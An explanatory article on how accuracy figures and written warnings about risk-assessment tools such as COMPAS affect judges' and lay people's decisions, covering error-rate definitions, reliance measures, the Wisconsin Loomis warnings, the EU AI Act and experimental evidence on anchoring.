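# Telling decision-makers how accurate a risk tool is: what numbers do to their judgement

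## What an accuracy figure does and does not tell a decision-maker

A risk tool is a checklist, statistical model or AI system that estimates how likely a bad outcome is in a given case, such as a defendant reoffending, a shadow on a scan being a tumour, or a borrower defaulting. It produces a score, a category such as "high risk", or a yes or no, and a person then decides what to do. Judges in some US courts see scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Radiologists and loan officers use other tools, and jurors may see a tool's output as evidence.

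Every risk tool makes mistakes, and there are two ways to tell its users so. A qualitative warning is a statement in words that the tool has limits or may err, like the ones the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered in 2016 for reports that contain COMPAS scores. An accuracy figure is any number that describes how often the tool is right or wrong over many cases. The figure is in a sense more informative, but it may not help anyone decide better. Researchers test whether it does by giving different people the same cases with different warnings or figures and comparing what they do.

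An accuracy figure may change what people believe about the tool, how often they follow it, and how often they are right. Much confusion comes from treating these as the same effect. Someone can learn that a tool is 70% accurate, repeat the number correctly an hour later, and still decide exactly as before. Hearing the number can also lead people to follow the tool more often and make more mistakes as a result.

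### One tool, several true figures

In a made-up example, a court uses a risk tool on 1,000 people, of whom 200 will reoffend. The tool flags 140 of those 200 as high risk. It also flags 240 of the 800 who will not reoffend.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Cleared | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the usual figures come out of this one table. They differ in which people go on the bottom of the fraction.

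| Figure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all people who reoffend | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all people the tool gets right | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | Share of reoffenders whom the tool flags | 140 of 200, or 70% |
| False positive rate (false alarm rate) | Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 240 of 800, or 30% |
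| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who do not reoffend | 240 of 380, or about 63% |
| False omission rate | Share of cleared people who do reoffend | 60 of 620, or about 10% |

A judge who knows only that the tool is 70% accurate may well put a flagged defendant's chance of reoffending at 70%. The correct figure is 37% (140 of the 380 people flagged). The 70% is an average over everybody, and 560 of the tool's 700 correct calls concern people who were not flagged. Similarly, "a 30% false alarm rate" can be misread as meaning that 30% of the alarms are false, when the true share is 63%.

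The false discovery rate is much closer to what this judge needs, but on its own it leads her to undervalue a flag. Although 63% of flags are wrong, flagged people reoffend at nearly twice the base rate and almost four times the rate of cleared people. Part of the problem is that all these error rates treat a flag as a prediction that the person *will* reoffend, whereas the court may take it to mean only that the person deserves a closer look. The most flattering figure in the table, that 90% of the people the tool clears do not reoffend, also needs a comparison. If people were cleared at random, 80% of them would not reoffend.

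A rule that flags nobody is right about 800 people in 1,000, which makes it 80% accurate. That is ten points better than the tool, but the rule misses every reoffender. Whether the court should prefer it depends on how much worse a missed reoffender is than a false alarm. Suppose one missed reoffender is as bad as *c* false alarms. The tool's mistakes are then as bad as 60*c* + 240 false alarms, compared with 200*c* for flagging nobody and 800 for flagging everybody. So the tool beats flagging nobody if *c* is above 240/140, or about 1.7, and beats flagging everybody if *c* is below 560/60, or about 9.3. Outside that range the court would do better without the tool. Choosing between rules by overall accuracy means setting *c* at 1, which few judges or doctors would accept if someone put it to them that way.

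Some of the figures also change when the tool is used where the reoffending rate is different. Suppose a second court adopts the tool, 500 in 1,000 people there reoffend, and the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. The tool now flags 350 reoffenders and 150 others. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but the false discovery rate has fallen from 63% to 30% and the false omission rate has risen from 10% to 30%. A user who has only the hit and false alarm rates must combine them with the local base rate to work out how likely a flagged person is to reoffend. Trained doctors as well as lay people can make mistakes in this step.

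### A number for the tool and a number for the case

All the figures so far describe the tool over many cases, but the decision-maker has only one. As Rechkemmer and Yin point out in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), an accuracy rate gives little insight into how likely any individual prediction is to be correct. Many AI systems can also supply a confidence score, which seems better suited to a single decision because it estimates how likely the system is to be right in that case. But this estimate is itself an output of the model, whereas overall accuracy comes from checking predictions against what happened. Rechkemmer and Yin note that raw confidence scores are often a poor match for the true chance of being correct.

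A tool is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence turn out right. Reports on risk tools also often quote the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the tool's predictions are right. A tool can also rank people well and still overestimate everyone's probability of reoffending.

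A tool's accuracy in use can also differ from its accuracy in testing, which developers usually measure on held-out data, cases they set aside while building the model. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, distinguish this stated accuracy from the observed accuracy, which users see on the cases they handle themselves. The two may differ because the new cases are unlike the old ones, or by chance. Over 20 cases, a tool that is truly 70% accurate will almost always score between 50% and 90%, so a probation officer who watches it for a week or two learns little about its true accuracy.

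### Following the tool, and following it when it is right

To find out whether people rely on a tool, a researcher needs to know what they would have decided without it. Most researchers therefore ask participants to decide, show them the tool's answer, and ask them to decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure. It is a little artificial, since a judge who opens a file will often find the score already inside, but without the first answer a researcher can't tell whether participants changed their minds.

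The crudest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the tool's. It is crude because people often agree with a tool before seeing its answer. The switch fraction covers only cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it as the number of decisions the person switched to agree with the tool, divided by the number of initial disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance itself in nearly the same way, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own decision.

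Neither fraction accounts for who was right. To include that, researchers sort the disagreements into four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how base rates affect reliance, describes them as follows.

| First decision | Tool's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays put | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |
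| Right | Wrong | Stays put | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first decision is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first decision when it is right and the advice is wrong. Ideally, both equal 1. Schemmer and colleagues defined the ratios in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the pair.

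A hypothetical example shows why the pair is necessary. Each probation officer judges 100 cases without the tool and gets 65 right. The tool gets 70 of the same cases right. Officer and tool agree on 65 cases, 50 correctly and 15 wrongly, and the officers don't change their decisions in those cases. Officer and tool disagree on the other 35; the tool is right in 20 of these and the officer in 15.

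| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Agreement fraction | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| RSR | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 75 | 63 | 70 |

Officers A and B follow the tool equally often, but A ends up more accurate than the tool alone, while B ends up less accurate than he was without it. An experiment that reported only how often officers switched to the tool's answer would miss this difference. Officer C, who always defers to the tool, is exactly as accurate as it is, and would appear to be its most trusting user on any measure of agreement.

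An accuracy figure should be said to improve judgement only if people who see it make more correct decisions than people who do not. A change in trust, in either direction, is not in itself an improvement. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for comparing decisions. Raees and Papangelis observe that a user may express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, which is not evidence that they can spot its errors. Beliefs are still worth measuring because they help to explain a result. After every prediction, Rechkemmer and Yin asked participants how likely they thought it was that the model was right, and kept these answers separate from whether participants followed the prediction.

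Authors define over-reliance differently. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever their final decision matches wrong advice, even if they had made the same mistake unaided. By that definition Officer A over-relies in 17 cases, but the tool had no part in 15 of them. A narrower definition counts only cases where a person follows wrong advice when their own judgement was, or would have been, right. This leaves Officer A with 2 cases, and it is the useful definition for judging how a tool affects people. Under-reliance is then rejecting right advice when one's own judgement was wrong.

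Guo and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is that counting errors after the fact mixes up two failings. Officer B took 8 of the 15 wrong pieces of advice, which looks like over-reliance, and turned down 14 of the 20 right ones, which looks like under-reliance. Should someone tell him to trust the tool more, or less? Their answer is to compare him with an ideally rational person who has the same information. Suppose, unrealistically, that the case files hold enough to settle every disagreement. The ideal officer would then switch 20 times in 35 and get 85 cases right. An officer who switched only 14 times, as B does, but always in the right cases, would get 79. So of the 22 correct decisions that B falls short, 6 come from following the tool too seldom and 16 from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. (They scale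 both by how much an ideal combination of person and tool could gain over the better of the two alone, which here is 15 cases.)

"This tool is 70% accurate" is the same statement in every case, so it doesn't help a decision-maker tell which disagreements the tool is right about. Guo and colleagues suggest that such a figure might correct a mistaken belief about how good the AI is in general, which could reduce the reliance loss. If an officer switches to the tool's answer in some disagreements, without regard to which ones the tool gets right, his expected number of correct decisions in 100 cases ranges from 65 if he never switches to 70 if he always does. An overall accuracy figure can therefore add at most 5 correct decisions per 100 cases, unless it also prompts him to look harder at the file. If the officers had been better than the tool, the same extra switching would have made their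 decisions worse. The false discovery and false omission rates are a little more informative because they give one number for flags and another for clearances. A confidence score, if it is any good, can also help because it can differ from case to case.

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally serious, a weakness that came up earlier with *c*. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer to score decisions by their payoff, which is clearly better when somebody can say how bad each kind of error is. In most of the experiments nobody has specified this, which leaves only the count of correct decisions to compare.

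### Why users now get the figures

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that researchers had proposed giving users performance figures to improve how they use machine recommendations, but that no conclusive evaluation had yet shown whether such information is useful, or to whom. *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, now requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" that testing has established and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" but does not name any metrics, so the provider of the invented tool could declare 70% accuracy, a 63% false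 discovery rate, or both. *Recital 74* urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but a recital only guides interpretation.

The figures go to deployers, the Act's word for those who use a system under their own authority, such as a court, hospital or bank. None of these articles requires that the judge or doctor see the number when making a decision. *Article 14*, in the Commission's text, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it, such as that judge or doctor, can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that by making providers responsible for this awareness, the Act does too little about the design and working conditions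 that cause the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The 2027 date, previously 2 August 2026, applies to credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples include tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts, probation officers and prisons among the high-risk uses. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025,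 with later updates) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

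## The warnings ordered by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, tested with and without numbers

The European duty to state a tool's accuracy has yet to take effect, but since July 2016 Wisconsin has required that judges be warned, in words, about risk scores. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his sentence because the trial judge had cited his COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but ordered that any presentence report containing COMPAS scores carry five written warnings. Researchers have since tested such warnings on lay people, in one case adding information about the low accuracy of machine predictions.

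### The challenge and the ruling

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives a judge background on the offender, came with a COMPAS assessment that put him at high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report cautioned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

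Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that a score based on group data is no basis for an individual sentence, and that COMPAS takes gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, said that a sentencing court does not know whether COMPAS compares the offender with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

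The justices rejected all of this. They reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the assessment and dispute the scores. They also held that a judge who weighs a score along with other factors is still sentencing an individual, and that including gender makes the tool more accurate. But they limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

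Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. It is hard to say what this distinction would look like in practice. In the experiments, relying on a tool means first disagreeing with it and then going along with it. Horne said at a later hearing that his sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The court accepted this as a sign that he had used the scores properly, so its example of proper use is a case in which the score changed nothing. Horne may also have underestimated the scores' effect on him. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of a risk tool, cites earlier findings that people underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School told the news organisation ProPublica that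 a high score will, other things being equal, make it much less likely that someone gets the minimum sentence or avoids prison.

### Five warnings and no error rate

The table below paraphrases the five warnings and sets beside each the figures that were already in print when the court ruled.

| Warning | Figures in print by July 2016 |
|---|---|
| Northpointe's trade secrecy has kept courts from learning how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores | None cited |
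| Scores rest on group data, so they pick out high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person | None cited |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as higher risk | In Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label |
| COMPAS uses a national sample, no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment | Validity of .50 to .73 across several studies; .70 in California; 71% accuracy in New York |
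| COMPAS's makers meant it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | None cited |

None of the warnings contains an error rate or any other number. The Florida comparison comes from ProPublica's analysis, which Northpointe disputes. The court cited this analysis, but the warning refers only to "questions". The figures in the fourth row are all in the court's own document, two of them in footnotes, but the court does not explain what the decimals measure. If they are AUCs, as validity figures for risk tools usually are, the lowest is no better than chance, and a busy judge would probably mistake California's .70 and New York's 71% for the same measure. An AUC near .70 would be normal for the field. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that studies of six pretrial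 tools, including COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

The court had reasons to avoid numbers. It said it could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited, and Wisconsin had no validation study of its own. A false discovery rate from New York would not apply in a state with a different rate of reoffending. The justices also did not understand COMPAS well, as Justice Shirley Abrahamson admitted. She complained that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get", she wrote. She would have required trial judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The majority asked only that officials update the warnings as new data came in, for instance if someone validated COMPAS in Wisconsin.

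The opinion does include one figure for how often people should disagree with the tool. The state's corrections department expected its staff to depart from the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that COMPAS does not take into account. This expected override rate is easy to mistake for the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong in 30% of cases and staff can recognise only a third of its mistakes, they should override it in 10% of cases, and its mistakes in the other 20% will go uncorrected.

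*State v. Loomis* (2017), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that the warnings would not work. Its main objection was that general scepticism does little to help a judge decide how much to discount a score, especially when the warnings leave out how strong the criticisms are. It also argued that most judges are unlikely to understand such tools, and that institutional pressure and the influence of a score the judge has already seen would outweigh a disclaimer. If the problem is that the warnings are vague, information about the tool's accuracy should help. Adding it will change little if people cannot use such information or the score influences them too strongly.

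### What people with jury experience did

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in fifty real past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. The researchers varied the warnings and the task. The results below follow a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of legal research institutes.

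| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Changed estimates of reoffending risk and confidence, but not bail decisions; participants got no better at identifying reoffenders |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision before the prediction appeared | Bail decisions still unaffected |
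| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | No change in results |
| Feedback, and payment for correct answers | A small effect, weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, and did so when it was closer to the truth |

People may well change their risk estimates and still make the same bail decisions, because bail is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a participant would refuse bail to anyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending, and the warnings lower her estimate for one defendant from 75% to 65%. She would still refuse bail. A 10-point drop would change her decision only if it took her estimate below 50%. An experimenter who had asked only for estimates would have reported that the court's warnings worked.

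Adding the accuracy figures that the court had left out made no real difference, even alongside plain language, which suggests that vagueness was not the only thing wrong with the warnings. One explanation is that the accuracy statement is the same in all fifty cases, so it can't show which predictions are wrong. It also lacks a comparison with unaided judgement, so someone who learns that a tool is often wrong still doesn't know whether she would be wrong more often without it.

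Participants may also have relied on the machine's advice too little for a warning to make much difference. In an earlier bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, participants who saw the advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. At that rate, a person who judges fifty defendants changes three or four answers. A warning that halved this number would alter fewer than two decisions per person, which an experiment could easily miss. Participants might have changed so few answers because they were asked for a first decision, and people tend to stick to an answer they have committed to. Engel and Grgić-Hlača checked for this by dropping the first decision in one version, and the court's warnings still had no effect on bail.

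Null results in online studies are often blamed on participants not reading the text, but the feedback and payment gave people a reason to read it. With these incentives alone, the effect was small and only weakly significant, which usually means that chance would produce such a result between 5% and 10% of the time. The effect became clearly significant once the researchers added strong graphical warnings. Participants then became more sceptical, as the court had wanted, but they rejected advice they should have taken.

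This is worse than no effect, and the reason is unclear. Each defendant either reoffended or did not, so the advice closest to the truth was a very high or very low score that turned out to be right. People who had just seen a strong warning about machines may have been especially suspicious of such confident predictions. A researcher who counted only how often people followed the tool would have judged this version the most successful.

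In a simulated diagnosis task, a general warning about possible errors and biases made lay people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. But the task and the kind of error were different, so this result doesn't show that the court's wording works.

### A disclaimer about race

Vaccaro and Waldo published a smaller experiment in 2019 that used just one of the court's warnings. They showed 225 people, recruited online, the profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County in Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal history. A third of the participants saw only this. Another third also saw the defendant's COMPAS score, and the rest saw the score with the warning below it. Everyone rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. Participants earned $1, plus $2 if they got more than 65% right.

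| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. The researchers asked participants afterwards how they had used the scores. Some said they had ignored them, others said they had relied on them heavily or used them as a starting point, and nobody mentioned the disclaimer.

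The disclaimer repeated the court's warning about minority offenders almost word for word and contained nothing about how often COMPAS is wrong, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of accuracy figures. Overall accuracy is also an odd way to judge the warning. Someone who took it seriously would presumably have trusted high scores less when the defendant was black, which could have prevented some false alarms and caused some reoffenders to be missed, with hardly any change in overall accuracy. A better test would compare errors for black and white defendants separately.

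The sample was also small, with 75 people in each group. Those who saw the disclaimer did 2.5 points better than those who saw the score alone. The p-value of 0.149 implies that this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gain of 6 points, which would be remarkable for a single sentence. The much larger study by Engel and Grgić-Hlača is better evidence that such warnings do little, although its 878 participants were split among at least seven versions.

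People who saw the COMPAS scores got about 20 of the 40 profiles right on average, no better than tossing a coin. Anyone who had copied COMPAS on every profile would have got 26 right. The scores still influenced people's judgement. When Vaccaro and Waldo raised or lowered the scores in a follow-up experiment, participants' own risk ratings moved in the same direction.

### From lay people to judges

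The Wisconsin court meant its warnings for sentencing judges, but neither experiment included sentencing judges. People with jury experience are slightly better stand-ins for judges than ordinary online volunteers, but jurors do not normally set bail or read risk scores.

Some of the differences between judges and participants in experiments suggest that the warnings would affect judges more. Judges, unlike participants, receive the warnings in a binding ruling that also requires them to name the other factors supporting the sentence, and an appeal court may read their explanation. Sentences also vary by months or years, so a small change in a judge's estimate of risk could shorten a prison term where it would not have reversed a bail decision. The court forbids judges to use the score to set the length of a sentence, but it is doubtful that they can ignore it.

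But other differences suggest that the warnings would affect judges less. A judge sees the same five paragraphs in report after report and probably stops reading them. Risk also matters less at sentencing than in bail decisions, because a sentencing judge must also consider punishment and deterrence, which COMPAS was not designed to assess. A judge who changes their view of the tool is therefore less likely to change the sentence.

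Studies of working judges offer some help, though they tested tools and explanations, not the court's warnings. The best is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In a random share of bail hearings, judges saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple scoring tool that recommends either release without payment or cash bail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it 70% of the time, including cases where they would have decided the same way anyway. Across the trial's 1,891 cases, the rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly between judges who saw the recommendation and those who did not.

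Extra information about a tool also seems to have little effect on judges who use it. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, researchers gave judges who already used the PSA explanations of how its recommendation would have differed if facts about the defendant had been different. The judges were confused at first. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they largely ignored them, and further training did not change their decisions. This was reasonable, since a judge has to rule on the actual defendant. An accuracy figure describes real cases, so judges might take it more seriously.

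Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools and that the evidence does not suggest they rely on them too heavily. In Virginia, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, the tool's influence on judges faded over time. This is a problem for the Wisconsin ruling, because the court ordered the warnings partly to stop judges from giving the scores undue weight. If judges are more inclined to disregard a score than to follow it, making them more sceptical will not correct how they use it.

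A warning could even do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policy documents, criticises the common assumption that a tool's mistakes are tolerable as long as a person has the discretion to correct them. The Wisconsin court reasoned this way, as did Indiana's supreme court in an earlier case. The article cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release someone, and that they are often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. A warning that led to more overrides of this sort would make decisions worse, including for the black defendants whom the court's warning about minority offenders was supposed to protect. In the Dane County data, however, following the PSA would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions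 did, so overriding it was frequently right.

The lay experiments therefore don't show how the warnings affect sentencing in Wisconsin, but they do count against the court's reasoning. The justices asserted, without citing any test, that the warnings would enable judges to give a score its proper weight. That is an empirical claim, and several hundred lay people have now read the same warnings without making better decisions. The warnings might still help judges, but that would need evidence.

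### When the tool is no better than its user

Whether it helps to tell people that a tool is inaccurate depends on their own accuracy. The participants in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment were far less accurate than COMPAS, so its 65% accuracy was a good reason for them to follow it, although it does not sound like one. A person who hears that a tool is wrong a third of the time, and does not know that she is wrong nearly half the time, may well decide to trust herself.

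Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which lay people did about as well as COMPAS, but attribute the result to the design, because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people in similar studies were considerably less accurate. In Green and Chen (2019), *Disparate Interactions*, people who received a tool's advice made better predictions than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the tool alone. People like these need to see the tool's accuracy beside their own, because telling them only that the tool has low accuracy is more likely to mislead than to help.

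Whether judges or risk tools are more accurate varies from court to court. In Dane County, the PSA misclassified more defendants than the judges did when they worked without it. In a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, judges released defendants with a 75% risk of failing to appear or of rearrest almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulation, an algorithm built for the study could have cut these outcomes by up to a quarter, but it is more sophisticated than the tools most courts use. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule a risk tool, and found that some beat its recommendations while others did worse. All of them would get the same warning, although only the better judges have good reason to trust themselves.

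An overall accuracy figure is almost no help when the person and the tool are equally accurate. The probation officers in the earlier example could gain 5 correct decisions in 100 by always switching to the tool's answer, but only because the tool was that much more accurate than they were. Without such a gap, a judge gains nothing by switching more or less often. She can improve only by choosing the right cases in which to switch.

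Angelova and colleagues found a clue to how a judge might improve on the tool's predictions. The judges who beat the tool were less likely to release defendants when the file showed aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups used facts that the tool's score leaves out, but only the first group chose facts that mattered. With so few judges, this is suggestive at best. Still, a list of the facts a tool leaves out, showing which ones deserve attention, would help a judge know what to look for in the file, and the five Wisconsin warnings don't include one.

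## How the risk score itself pulls the judgement

The Wisconsin warnings are meant to change what a judge thinks of a score, but a number can influence even people who think it is worthless. This effect is called anchoring, and it happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a roulette wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then guess what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People who spun a 10 guessed 25% on average and people who spun a 65 guessed 45%, though none of them can have thought the wheel was evidence.

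The anchoring index measures the size of the pull as the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, that is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 36%. An index of 0% means the anchor made no difference, and 100% means the average estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

The index can also be read as the weight people give the anchor. Suppose each person's estimate is *w* times the anchor plus (1 − *w*) times the estimate they would have made without it. If anchors are assigned at random, the second term is about the same in both groups and cancels in the subtraction, so the index is about *w*.

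Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people much from anchoring. When estate agents valued a house after reading its asking price, the anchoring index was 41%, against 48% for business students. Judges are susceptible too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which judges threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The judges gave five months on average after a low throw and eight after a high one.

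### COMPAS scores moved by three points

After finding no significant effect from the court's disclaimer about race, Vaccaro and Waldo ran a second experiment to test whether COMPAS scores act as anchors. They used the same 40 defendants but falsified the scores, lowering each by three points for one group (never below 0) and raising it by three for the other (never above 10). The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second at 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of about 57%. At that rate, a defendant with a real score of 5, shown to one group as a 2 and to the other as an 8, would get ratings about 3.4 points apart.

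The two averages suggest an index somewhat smaller than 57%. They differ by 2.08 points. The displayed scores differed by six points for defendants in the middle of the scale and by less near its ends, because scores could not go beyond them. A real 9, for example, became a 6 or a 10. Dividing 2.08 by a gap of six gives 35%, and dividing it by four gives 52%. Only a real score of 10 produces a gap smaller than four. The average of 40 separate indices need not equal the index of the averages, but 57% still looks high. Even 35% is a large effect, about the same as the roulette wheel's.

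It is less clear whether this is a bias, because a COMPAS score, unlike a roulette wheel, is evidence. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the score, and the real scores had been more accurate than unaided people, so it would have been sensible to give the score a good deal of weight. It is more worrying that people who could see each defendant's age, charge and record did not correct for a three-point error. If people give the score a weight of one half, a three-point error in the score becomes an error of a point and a half in their judgement.

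The published results of this experiment are about ratings only. They do not show how many yes-or-no predictions changed with the scores.

### Why an accuracy figure may leave the pull in place

Vaccaro and Waldo gave participants in the second experiment no accuracy figure. Adding "this tool is right 65% of the time" might not have made the ratings move less, since the roulette wheel influenced people's judgements even though everybody could see that it had no accuracy at all.

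A judge also can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a particular score is too high or too low. If a tool that is wrong a third of the time gives a defendant an 8, the true risk might be lower, but she can't work out from the figure how much lower. She can only give the score less weight and her own view more. That works well if her view is independent of the score, but it may not be if she saw the 8 before opening the file, because the score may have led her to pay more attention to the defendant's old convictions than to the steady job.

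Suppose she would have rated the defendant a 4 without the tool, but reading the file with the tool's score of 8 in mind raises her own rating to 6. The table shows her final rating depending on how much weight she then gives the tool's score.

| Weight on the score | She formed her view before seeing the 8 | She formed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 | 7 |
| One quarter | 5 | 6.5 |
| None | 4 | 6 |

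If an accuracy figure leads her to cut the weight she gives the score from a half to a quarter, her rating falls by a full point in the middle column but by only half a point in the last. Even if she decides to ignore the score, her rating is still two points too high. She would probably say, and believe, that the score had not affected her.

The accuracy figure could just as easily increase the score's influence. Someone who had assumed that the tool was little better than a coin toss should give it more weight on learning that it is right 65% of the time.

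### Advice that changed few minds

In the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice seemed to have very little effect on people's predictions. The researchers asked 103 people in the United States, most with jury experience, to read 50 short profiles of defendants and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and a statement that the program was right for 68% of defendants. They then answered again, with their first answer still in view.

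Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers. That figure understates their willingness to follow the program, because their first answer already matched the program's in 3,692 cases. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, a switch fraction of 23%. In the other 50 changes, participants abandoned an answer the program had just confirmed, and they may have been careless.

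The participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well short of the program's 68%. These percentages imply that the program was right in about 930 of the disagreements and the participants in about 530. If the participants had made the same numbers of changes towards and away from the advice but chosen which answers to change at random, their accuracy would also have risen by 1.4 points. So they switched too seldom and showed no sign of knowing when to switch.

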